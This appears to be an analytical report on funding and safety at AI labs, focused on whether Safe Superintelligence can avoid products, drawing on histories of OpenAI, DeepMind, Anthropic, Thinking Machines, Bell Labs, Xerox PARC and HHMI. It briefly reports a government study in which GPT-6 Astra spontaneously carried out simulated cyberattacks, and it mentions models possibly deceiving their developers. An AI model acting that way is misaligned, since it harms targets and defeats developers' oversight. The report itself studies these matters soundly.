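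So even as a charity with no customers or shareholders, OpenAI came under funding pressure from a donor. Musk then suggested merging it into Tesla. Altman testified that he refused because he doubted OpenAI could keep to its mission there. "Fundamentally, Tesla needs to serve its customers and sell cars," he said, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). Altman now runs the company behind ChatGPT, but his reason for refusing was close to SSI's argument about products.

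All of these witnesses had a lot to gain or lose. OpenAI was defending itself, Musk owned a competitor, and Sutskever's shares in OpenAI were worth about $7 billion at the time (Reuters, *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*). But both sides agreed that research on this scale was expensive. In December 2018, after leaving the board, Musk had written to OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

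The jury did not rule on Musk's allegations because it found that he had sued too late (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026), so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal.

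### Fifteen months without products

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Any profit beyond investors' caps would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the company would need to spend billions on computing and staff, but would focus on new technology, "not commercial products" (OpenAI, 2019). They hoped to work out how to earn a return "only once we've created safe AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work.

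OpenAI's plan was very close to SSI's 2024 plan, but OpenAI also published safeguards of a kind that SSI has not. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and every investor and employee signed a statement that the mission came before their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could own shares, and only directors without shares could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a lab that shared its values, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

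Fifteen months later, in June 2020, OpenAI launched its first product, an API that let other companies' software send text to OpenAI's models and get text back. The models came from the GPT-3 family, which could attempt almost any task in English. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, called the launch OpenAI's first step into the corporate world.

OpenAI (2020) gave two main reasons for selling access to its models. The income would help pay for research and safety work, and OpenAI would learn what goes wrong when people use AI in the real world. The second reason is an early version of OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment.

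A simpler explanation for the timing of the launch is that OpenAI now had something people would pay for. A need for money alone doesn't explain it very well, because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in July 2019 and OpenAI was probably not about to run out less than a year later. When OpenAI ruled out products in 2019, it gave up little revenue, because it had no model that many businesses wanted. Once it had GPT-3, ruling them out would have meant giving up much more. Within about three months of the launch, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

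This is a worrying precedent for SSI because it suggests that a lab can raise plenty of money from investors and still start selling products once its research works. SSI now says it has research worth scaling up.

The API was not obviously bad for safety, though, because it gave OpenAI ways to limit misuse. OpenAI admitted only approved customers at first, reviewed each application before it went live, and could cut off anyone who used the models for spam or harassment. It looked especially closely at applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. OpenAI had no such control over GPT-2, an earlier model it had hesitated to publish, once other people had copies. A charity that published everything, as OpenAI first intended to do, would have found it harder to stop misuse than OpenAI did when it sold access to GPT-3.

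### ChatGPT and the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview" and began charging for a better version the following February. Helen Toner, a director of the nonprofit at the time, later said the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. If so, the board that legally controlled OpenAI had no say in ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's managers may not have seen the release as a big decision, since the company already sold developers access to similar models.

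A year later, the board used its power to dismiss Altman, then took him back. Sutskever testified at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said in a recorded deposition that Altman had once wrongly told her lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. During the crisis, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said he was "not excited" by the idea, and the merger didn't happen.

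In October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares, and Microsoft about 27 per cent (Nolan, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, 2025). Current and former staff and other investors hold the remaining 47 per cent. All shareholders now own ordinary stock (OpenAI, *Our structure*), so their returns are no longer capped.

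Whether the Foundation is poorer as a result depends on how much the company eventually pays out. Suppose investors had put $10 billion into the old company, with returns capped at 100 times that, or $1 trillion. If the company paid out $500 billion in total, the investors would get all of it and the nonprofit nothing. With its current 26 per cent of the shares, the Foundation would get $130 billion. The nonprofit would get the same amount under either arrangement if the total were about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, it would get $4 trillion under the caps but only $1.3 trillion now. The actual break-even point will differ, because the real caps were lower for later investors and the Foundation may get more shares after 15 years if the price has risen more than tenfold.

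Investors also now have more reason to gamble on an enormous success. In this example, they would have received none of the $4 trillion between $1 trillion and $5 trillion under the old caps, but now they would get 74 per cent of it.

The Foundation kept formal control of the business. It appoints all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time, and its safety committee oversees the whole company. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the Foundation's board, but when the restructuring took effect every other Foundation director also sat on the board of the business, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI promised to move a second director to the Foundation alone within a year. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that OpenAI had made several changes after talks with the attorneys general of California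 and Delaware.

OpenAI again gave the cost of the work as its reason. Altman told the court that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

### DeepMind and its ethics board

DeepMind's founders paid for their research by selling the lab to Google in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started it in London in 2010. Hassabis has said in interviews that he wanted Google's computing power and was tired of spending his time on fundraising.

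In return, the founders asked Google to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and Google agreed. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, Hal Hodson reported that a contract signed before the sale went further and gave the ethics board control over any AGI that DeepMind might build. If the contract was as he described, it was a much stronger safeguard than anything SSI has made public. But Google never said who sat on the board, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it did anything.

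For the next nine years DeepMind mostly did research. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and its AlphaFold system later learned to predict the shapes of proteins. DeepMind earned money almost entirely from other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, for work such as cutting the energy needed to cool data centres. Alphabet tolerated losses that few venture funds would have accepted. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it.

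DeepMind had one product for outside customers, an app called Streams that warned hospital staff about patients with kidney problems. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. By then DeepMind had appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its health business and publish its findings. Google later moved that business into its own health division and closed the panel. This is fairly direct evidence of a safeguard being lost in a commercial reorganisation, though the panel protected patients' data and did not deal with dangerous AI.

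The founders also tried to win back some independence. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating with Google over a new legal structure, perhaps one like a nonprofit's. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Hassabis told his staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Instead, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

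In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, to speed up its progress in AI. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis took charge of the combined lab, which builds the Gemini models for Google's products. The lab published a safety framework in 2024, so the merger did not end its formal safety work.

Google's funding spared DeepMind from having to find customers or raise money for longer than SSI has existed. That protection weakened when a rival's product threatened Google's own business. Because Google owned DeepMind, it could then decide what the lab worked on. Alphabet and Nvidia own shares in SSI but, as far as is publicly known, have no such control. Sutskever's refusal to sell SSI to Meta therefore looks wiser, even if SSI has to keep raising money as a result.

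### Anthropic before and after Claude

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They started the company in 2021 and said it would focus on research at first, but that they expected commercial opportunities later. Unlike SSI, Anthropic never ruled out releasing a product before it reached some distant goal.

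Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the development of more capable AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed, so a release would do less to speed up AI development.

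For most of a year, Anthropic held back a model it could have sold. This may be the best evidence for SSI's argument in any of these histories, because Anthropic had no products at the time, and so no sales to protect and no subscribers waiting for a new model. OpenAI released its chatbot first, Google rushed to respond, and Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the race by a few months at most.

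Anthropic justifies having products by arguing that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, which are expensive to train. Some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and some methods of controlling AI work only when a model is good enough to understand instructions or criticise its own answers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, says that commercial success pays for this research and gives the company more influence over policy and the rest of the industry.

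A critic can accept every step of this argument and still worry that, if each careful lab has to stay at the frontier to study it, they all help to advance it, and the safety research has to start again on a stronger model. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, Anthropic said its next big model would cost $1 billion over 18 months, and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. A lab that tells investors this is promising to compete for the lead, whatever it plans to do with what it gains.

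SSI also needs powerful models to study, so this argument is no reason for it to give up its own safety research. It disagrees with Anthropic mainly about who should pay for this work.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). It closed that day worth about $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.8 trillion including shares promised to staff. This difference explains much of the disagreement between press reports.

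The listing gave the people who bought shares very little power. One special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes, and another lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors, according to the prospectus details in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Fried and Reiter note that a large enough majority of shareholders can abolish the trust. But if the founders' share counts in that vote, the majority would have to include them.

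This partly answers the fear that investors always end up in control. But it makes Anthropic's safety policy depend heavily on its founders, who have a large financial interest of their own. They hold about 10 per cent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the sale price.

Compute creates more pressure than shareholders' votes. Anthropic has committed to buy or lease about $895 billion of goods and services, almost all of it computing capacity and related infrastructure, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and raised roughly $105 billion for itself in November, including private sales to companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet. Together, these cover the first year easily but only just over a quarter of the total. The rest has to come from customers, new investors or lenders. Amodei has said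 the company would like to borrow at some point, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

Anthropic once kept its model off the market for safety reasons, but it now needs hundreds of billions of dollars from sales to meet its contracts. It took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so it is evidently counting on very fast growth, which a long pause would put at risk.

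On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei said that a stronger financial position only reinforced its resolve to do the right thing (Gândul, *Anthropic a debutat pe Nasdaq cu o evaluare record*). The six-week training delay he announced 11 days later gives that some support. But nine months before the listing, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause.

### Thinking Machines after its first product

Thinking Machines never promised to stay out of the market. Murati founded it in February 2025 as a public benefit corporation and raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation five months later (The Daily Upside, *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup*). She said publicly at the time that the company would release its first product within a couple of months, and it released that product, Tinker, in October.

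Tinker lets customers adapt freely available models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so the lab could sell it without first finishing a powerful model of its own. It also creates an unusual safety problem, because a customer could use it to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Wired reported at the launch that the lab was vetting people who asked for access and planned to add automated checks later. OpenAI had also begun with approved customers in 2020.

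Even with its small product, Thinking Machines still needed large investors. In March 2026 it agreed to use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems from 2027, and Nvidia bought shares in it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had estimated that building a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50 to $60 billion. Thinking Machines may rent this capacity and pay over many years, but the full cost is at least 25 times the money it first raised and 500 times the yearly revenue it had reached by September.

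Thinking Machines Lab has since sought more money. In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more. A later report put the amount at $5 to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia (Dina, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, 2026). By early November, the venture firm Accel was leading a $5 billion round that had not yet closed (*Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab*, 2026, relaying Business Insider). The lab had just updated Tinker to make it better at automating programming.

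Many people have left Thinking Machines. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, went to Meta in October 2025, and three more co-founders returned to OpenAI at the start of 2026, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup de inteligență artificială, fondat de o IT-istă născută în Albania*. Стаценко (2026) reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team has left. Rivals' higher pay seems to be the main reason, and no public evidence links the departures to Tinker. SSI also lost a co-founder to Meta, though it had not sold anything.

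It is too early to say how selling Tinker has affected safety at the lab. Thinking Machines says it wants to build AI that is safer and more reliable than its rivals' systems, and nothing public suggests it has given up its public benefit status. But that status does not commit it to any particular test or delay, so outsiders have little to check.

### Reading the four histories together

| Lab | From founding to first sale | Main reason for needing money | Main safety arrangement since then |
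|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4½ years | Compute | The nonprofit keeps control, but investors' returns have no cap |
| DeepMind | Just over 3 years, when it sold itself | Compute, and relief from fundraising | Google never named the ethics board and refused independence |
| Anthropic | About 2 years | Compute for safety research | The trust elects most directors, but the pledge to pause has gone |
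| Thinking Machines | 8 months | Compute, to judge by its Nvidia deal | Public benefit status, apparently unchanged |

The need for compute is listed as a reason in every row of the table. It is a more flattering reason than wanting to get rich. In OpenAI's case, though, an opponent's emails support it, and the amounts all these companies have since spent or promised make it believable for the others.

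The need for compute better explains why a lab needs investors than why it needs customers. OpenAI took investors' money in 2019 so that it could go on without products, and Thinking Machines had $2 billion before it sold anything. Early sales could have paid for only a small part of either lab's computing. A lab finds it hard to do without customers later, when it wants to sign computing contracts on Anthropic's scale. SSI's tenfold expansion is still far short of that scale.

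All four of these labs turned to products, but that doesn't show how common the turn is among research labs, because the list includes only labs that sold products or were themselves sold. They are famous largely because they built something people wanted, and labs that ran out of money or stayed small are missing from the list. A fair test would follow every AI lab founded in, say, 2024 for ten years. By The Economist's count, which Singh reports, most neolabs have released nothing commercial so far, but nearly all are too young for that to mean much.

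The last column doesn't show that selling products makes a lab less safe, either. Google's promises to DeepMind had little effect even though the lab had hardly any outside customers at the time. Selling GPT-3 led OpenAI to review how customers used it, and Anthropic published its first safety framework six months after it released Claude. The safeguards that failed most clearly were OpenAI's board in 2023 and DeepMind's bid for independence. Both failed because the people meant to enforce them had less bargaining power than the staff, investors or owner who opposed them, which can also happen at a lab without products.

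SSI can mostly learn from OpenAI how long plans to operate without products last. The plan Sutskever co-wrote in 2019, with investors but no products, lasted 15 months, and SSI has already kept to its own for about twice that. OpenAI went four and a half years before its first sale, counting its years as a charity. SSI will be that old at the end of 2028.

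## What Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and other shielded labs show

Some industrial labs have done research for decades without having to support themselves financially. The two most famous are Bell Labs, whose scientists invented the transistor, and Xerox PARC, which developed much of the modern personal computer. Their researchers did not have to look for customers or investors because each lab belonged to a company that already had a very profitable product.

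### Bell Labs and the telephone bill

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, whose Bell System companies provided most American telephone service. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 per cent of its local ones. AT&T's local companies bought all their equipment from its factories, which used the lab's research to build it.

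Regulators limited what AT&T could charge but let it cover its costs and earn a return on its investments. Suppose a telephone monopoly has 10 million subscribers and a lab that costs $50 million a year. If regulators accept the lab as a cost of running the network, each subscriber pays $5 a year for it, and no rival can offer a lower price by skipping research. SSI has no captive customers it can charge for its research in this way.

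AT&T also had a practical reason to pay for science with no obvious use. When it founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which discoveries would improve electrical communication. So AT&T paid for basic research in many fields and assumed the results would be useful somewhere in such a large company. Many weren't, and a government investigation in 1934 found that the Bell System owned or controlled 9,255 patents but was using only 4,225 of them.

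The lab was separate from the factories and the local telephone companies, but it also had to support the network's daily needs, so many of its staff could not choose their own problems. In 1950 it had 6,000 employees, about a third of them professional scientists and engineers. Four of that year's staff later won Nobel prizes in physics. Besides the transistor, the lab produced information theory, the solar cell and the laser, all between 1947 and 1957.

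### Sharing the transistor

Bell Labs was far more open than SSI. In April 1952 more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day course on the transistor, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. Each company had paid a $25,000 licence fee. The fees came to only $1 million, so they can't have been AT&T's main reason for sharing the invention. Jack Morton, who led the transistor's development, argued that AT&T would benefit from other companies' improvements.

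AT&T also faced a government lawsuit, filed in 1949, for monopolising telephone equipment, and the lab's president, Mervin Kelly, wanted to show that Bell shared its inventions willingly, according to PBS. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that use of the transistor spread much faster after AT&T began to license it and teach others how to make it.

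The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept its factories but had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without charge, except to three large companies that already had agreements with it. It also had to license later patents for reasonable fees and stay out of every business except telecommunications. Bell's scientists published their research widely, although the decree did not require them to.

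Watzinger and his co-authors measured how much other companies built on the free patents by counting citations, since an inventor who builds on a patent has to cite it even if it is free to use. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners. The comparison patents matched the Bell patents in year, technical field and number of citations received before 1949.

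Other companies cited the two groups at almost the same rate until 1954. They then began to cite Bell's patents more, by 17 per cent over the first five years. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 per cent among large, old companies. There was no increase in telecommunications, probably because AT&T's local companies still refused to connect telephones that its own factories hadn't made.

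Watzinger and colleagues were studying competition, and they treat faster invention as a benefit. But someone who wants rival AI labs to move more slowly could read the same result as support for SSI's secrecy, since opening up a leading lab's work helped others, especially newcomers, to build on it.

The decree also shifted Bell Labs' work towards telecommunications, the only business AT&T was still allowed to run. Its researchers had no launch dates to meet, but the interests of whoever paid them still influenced their work.

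### After the break-up

The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time the settlement broke the company up. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional ones, and kept its long-distance service, its factories and Bell Labs. The local companies could now buy equipment from any supplier, and the share they bought from AT&T's factories fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986.

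On the day of the break-up, the New York Times warned that Bell Labs might lose research funds and turn towards short-term product development. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) tested a version of that fear in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*. They estimate that Bell's patenting fell by about 107 patents a year, or 24 per cent, compared with what it would have been without the break-up, but the number of its most important patents did not fall. US telecommunications patenting as a whole rose by 19 per cent relative to similar fields, or by about 1,065 patents a year, because other companies more than made up for Bell's decline.

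This suggests that the most sheltered lab in the country was not indispensable, and that the monopoly that paid for it had held other inventors back. But patents are a poor measure of research not aimed at a product, and these estimates cover only patents filed by 1990. The newspaper may have been right about the longer run. AT&T handed Bell Labs to a new equipment company, Lucent, in 1996. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and in 2008 the merged company announced it was pulling out of basic physics research.

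### What PARC earned for Xerox

Xerox introduced the first successful plain-paper copier in 1959 and made enormous profits from it. In 1970 its chief scientist, Jack Goldman, used some of that money to found the Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC, in California. Xerox's senior managers and its copier factories were on the other side of the country. The distance gave PARC's researchers a lot of freedom, but it also left them with little contact with the people who would have to make and sell their inventions.

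Within a few years PARC had built a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical user interface, which lets people use windows and pictures instead of typing commands. It had also developed Ethernet, still a standard way of connecting computers. Xerox got little from the interface. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi write in *The decline of science in corporate R&D* that Apple and Microsoft "reaped the rewards". In 1979 Xerox let Apple's engineers see PARC's work in return for a chance to buy Apple shares. Xerox's own version, the Star, went on sale in 1981 for more than $16,000 and sold badly.

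PARC also developed the laser printer, which by most accounts brought Xerox billions of dollars, much more than PARC had cost. The common belief that PARC earned Xerox nothing is therefore wrong. Gary Starkweather started working on laser printing in the late 1960s at another Xerox lab, where his managers showed little interest, and then moved to PARC. By 1977 Xerox was selling the 9700, which could print two pages a second.

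The 9700 printer was much easier for Xerox to sell than the Star computer. Xerox based the printer on one of its large copiers, so it already had suitable factories, repair staff and customers. To sell the Star, it had to learn a new business. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi similarly argue that the owners of corporate labs in general were especially likely to miss out on a discovery when it belonged to an unrelated industry.

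PARC is therefore a mixed precedent for a lab that hopes to do research first and work out later how to make money. One success in its first decade paid for everything else, and investors in neolabs hope for the same. But Xerox could afford to wait for that success because it was already selling copiers, and it knew how to sell the result. SSI would have to build a sales business, or use another company's, when its research succeeded.

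In 1975 Xerox settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its patents, which made its copier business less secure, and Japanese manufacturers later took much of the market. PARC still remained a division of Xerox until 2002, when Xerox made it a separate subsidiary that had to find outside clients as well as do research for Xerox. In 2023 Xerox gave PARC to SRI International, a nonprofit research institute.

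### Why rich companies did less science

Arora and his co-authors found that corporate science shrank after 1980, which suggests that a research lab needs more than a profitable parent to flourish. They matched 452,297 scientific papers published between 1980 and 2006 with more than 4,000 publicly traded American companies that did research and held patents. Among companies that published papers, the average number of papers a year fell by about 60 per cent, while the average number of patents roughly doubled.

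Part of the drop came from new companies that had never done much science. To remove that effect, the three economists looked at changes within companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s. The average company fell from about 19 papers a year to about 14 over a decade, and the losses were mostly in good journals and highly cited papers. IBM published 1,212 papers in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its annual patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

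One possible explanation is that companies did as much science as before but kept more of it to themselves. In 1989, for example, IBM began requiring its scientists to earn a quarter to half of their performance points through patents. The economists can't rule out this explanation, but they think it is unlikely to be the main one.

They argue against another explanation, that research had simply become more expensive. If it had, the expertise a company already possessed should have become more valuable, just as existing houses do when building costs rise. Instead, stock market investors and acquirers valued a company's record of scientific papers less than before, while they valued patents about as much. That suggests the companies were earning less from doing their own science, even though their inventions still drew on science as much as ever.

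Companies may have found it easier to buy inventions from universities and start-ups. They had also become more specialised, so a surprising discovery was less likely to fit something they sold. Impatient shareholders are another possible cause, but Arora and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

The retreat of corporate labs helps explain why there is room for neolabs, since large companies that do less exploratory research themselves need to buy it from someone else. It also suggests that a rich owner may not keep funding a lab indefinitely. Most of these companies could presumably have afforded to continue their research, but they cut back when it no longer seemed worthwhile. DeepMind's years inside Google similarly depended on Google's willingness to keep funding it.

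### Scientists who were allowed to fail

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a biologist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and urged him to drop the third, a method of changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway and shared a Nobel prize for it in 2007. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had failed to get good results before the grant ran out.

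Capecchi took the risk on a short grant, but most scientists might not. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examined whether more of them would take such risks if a funder promised to tolerate failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit, makes roughly that promise. The table compares its terms with those of a standard NIH grant and the usual practice of venture investors.

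| | NIH grant | HHMI appointment | Venture money in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Usually three to five years | Usually five years, and most scientists get a second term | Often a year or two |
| What the funder pays for | A project with defined results | A scientist, who may change projects | A company with goals for the next round |
| What happens after a poor start | Renewal is difficult | The first review is lenient, and anyone dropped gets two more years of money | The next round is expensive or doesn't happen |

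The three economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still depended on ordinary grants. They left out anyone without a close match in the other group, leaving 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize-winners. They then compared how each group's output changed, giving more weight to prize-winners who resembled the HHMI scientists in factors such as earlier hits and funding.

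By the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent and nearly doubled the number that ranked among the most cited 1 per cent. HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This is good evidence that they were taking more risks, because if the committee had merely picked the best people, we would not expect more failures.

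For about three years the HHMI scientists did no better than the comparison group, and they pulled ahead only after four or five. That is longer than the couple of years of patience Gross asked of SSI's investors. Nobody has shown that AI research follows a similar timetable, but if it does, investors who judge a lab after two years will do so before the benefits appear.

The study has weaknesses. HHMI did not choose scientists at random, so its judges may have picked people who were already about to do original work. HHMI scientists also had much more money and published no more papers per dollar than the others. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and says the scheme probably would not work for more than a narrow elite. That limit matters less for SSI, since a lab of about 50 people can choose to hire only an elite.

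HHMI's tolerance also had limits. About 15 per cent of its scientists lost their appointments at the first review and 28 per cent of the remainder at the second, so roughly four in ten had gone after two terms. The second review depended much more than the first on what the scientists had achieved. This fits a theory by Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists, that the best way to encourage exploration is to forgive early failure and reward long-term success.

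In Manso's theory, a funder does better if it can commit in advance not to drop someone after a bad start, even if dropping them would by then make sense. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". Investors who pay in stages avoid that commitment, though some may give up on a company less readily than others. Azoulay and colleagues cite research by Tian and Wang, who found that start-ups with more forgiving venture investors went on to be more innovative.

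### Risky research and dangerous technology

These studies support the part of SSI's case that concerns research. People who don't have to show results soon seem more willing to try unusual ideas, and they sometimes make important discoveries. That could help alignment research, which may take years to produce anything a company can use. OpenAI's superalignment team had a compute budget that managers revised every quarter, which is far less stable support than an HHMI appointment provides.

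But all three groups of economists counted patents, papers or citations, not how carefully anyone handled a dangerous invention. AT&T did handle one when it ran Sandia National Laboratories, a main site for developing American nuclear weapons. It did that work for the government under military secrecy, so even a good safety record there would be weak evidence of how scientists behave without pressure from customers and investors.

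A "risky" project in the HHMI study was one that might produce a paper nobody cited. When it failed, the scientist lost time and the funder lost money. An AI lab's failure can hurt people outside the lab, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so forgiving failure could be a bad habit there. A lab needs to forgive a researcher whose safety method doesn't work, but be much stricter with one who runs a powerful model without adequate safeguards.

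SSI's staff presumably own shares, a long-term reward of the kind Manso's theory recommends for encouraging original research. But when a lab has nothing else to sell, shares also make a reckless release more tempting. HHMI's scientists faced no comparable temptation, because most of their reward was a renewed appointment and the respect of other scientists.

A lab also doesn't have to give up products to offer researchers this kind of security. Bell Labs and PARC offered it inside companies with large sales. OpenAI or Anthropic could appoint safety researchers for five years, guarantee them a fixed amount of compute and let them change projects without asking permission. This would cost either company a small part of its revenue, whereas SSI would have to pay for the same guarantee out of its investors' money.

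The most important inventions of Bell Labs and Xerox PARC spread to other companies. AT&T licensed the transistor, and William Shockley, one of its inventors, left to start a semiconductor company in California. Xerox showed its interface to Apple, and several PARC researchers later went to work there. A lab that wanted to hold back a dangerous method would have to guard its secrets and retain its staff better than either of these labs did.

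## Is development without products less visible and more concentrated?

SSI guards its secrets much more closely than Bell Labs or Xerox PARC did. This secrecy makes its work harder for rivals and thieves to copy, but also harder for anyone else to check whether it is safe. Most of what outsiders know about the safety of AI models comes from companies with models to sell.

### What a sale reveals

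When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a major model, it publishes a system card, or safety report. The company decides what goes into the card, but critics can compare it with the previous one, as Mowshowitz did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Users and academics can also try the model themselves. Business customers can ask for more evidence. A bank, for example, will usually want to see an independent audit of the supplier's security before handing over its data. But such audits mostly concern the bank's data, not whether the model might deceive its developer.

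Governments also test models that companies sell. In September 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks far more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI would probably not have publicized that result itself. The institute can test a model that isn't on sale only if the developer gives it access, and a lab with no launch planned has less reason to do so.

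Releasing a model can also make a company apply stricter safety standards. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said the company wants its models to be safe for internal use too, but that those it ships to users face "an extremely high bar". She did not explain how much lower the bar is for internal use. A lab that never releases a model might never have to meet the higher standard.

### What SSI has shown the public

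SSI released no model, paper or research demonstration in the 29 months to mid-November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). SSI's founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, includes no safety framework or test results and names no outside evaluator. SSI does not appear to have published any of these elsewhere.

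SSI may have all of them in private. A lab of about 50 people could have strict rules and have invited outside testers on condition of confidentiality. But outsiders can't rely on that, and SSI has given little indication that it wants them to. CTech found in 2025 that its Tel Aviv office had no sign and that the company had no logo or public roadmap. The Wall Street Journal, as cited in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, reported that Sutskever had told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb".

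CTech also reported that many of SSI's staff worked from home. That is odd for a company that took job candidates' phones at the door, since a home is usually much easier to break into than an office. The risk is smaller if employees can't access the most sensitive work from home.

Nvidia, which saw SSI's research before investing, is the only outsider known to have looked at it closely. Their joint announcement, published by Nvidia, describes the research as a route to "robustly aligned" AI. But Nvidia was deciding whether to invest, which is a different question from whether SSI's models are safe.

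FutureSearch, which uses AI to make forecasts, estimates a 42 per cent chance that SSI will have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. It gives the next most likely outcome, a paper or a demonstration, a 30 per cent chance. These are rough guesses, and *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), the article that gives them, misdates Sutskever's interview with Patel by eight months.

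### California's revenue test

Since SSI volunteers so little information, the law would have to make it disclose more. SSI has an office in Palo Alto, so the most relevant law is California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or has started to train one and intends to pass that threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is "large" only if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

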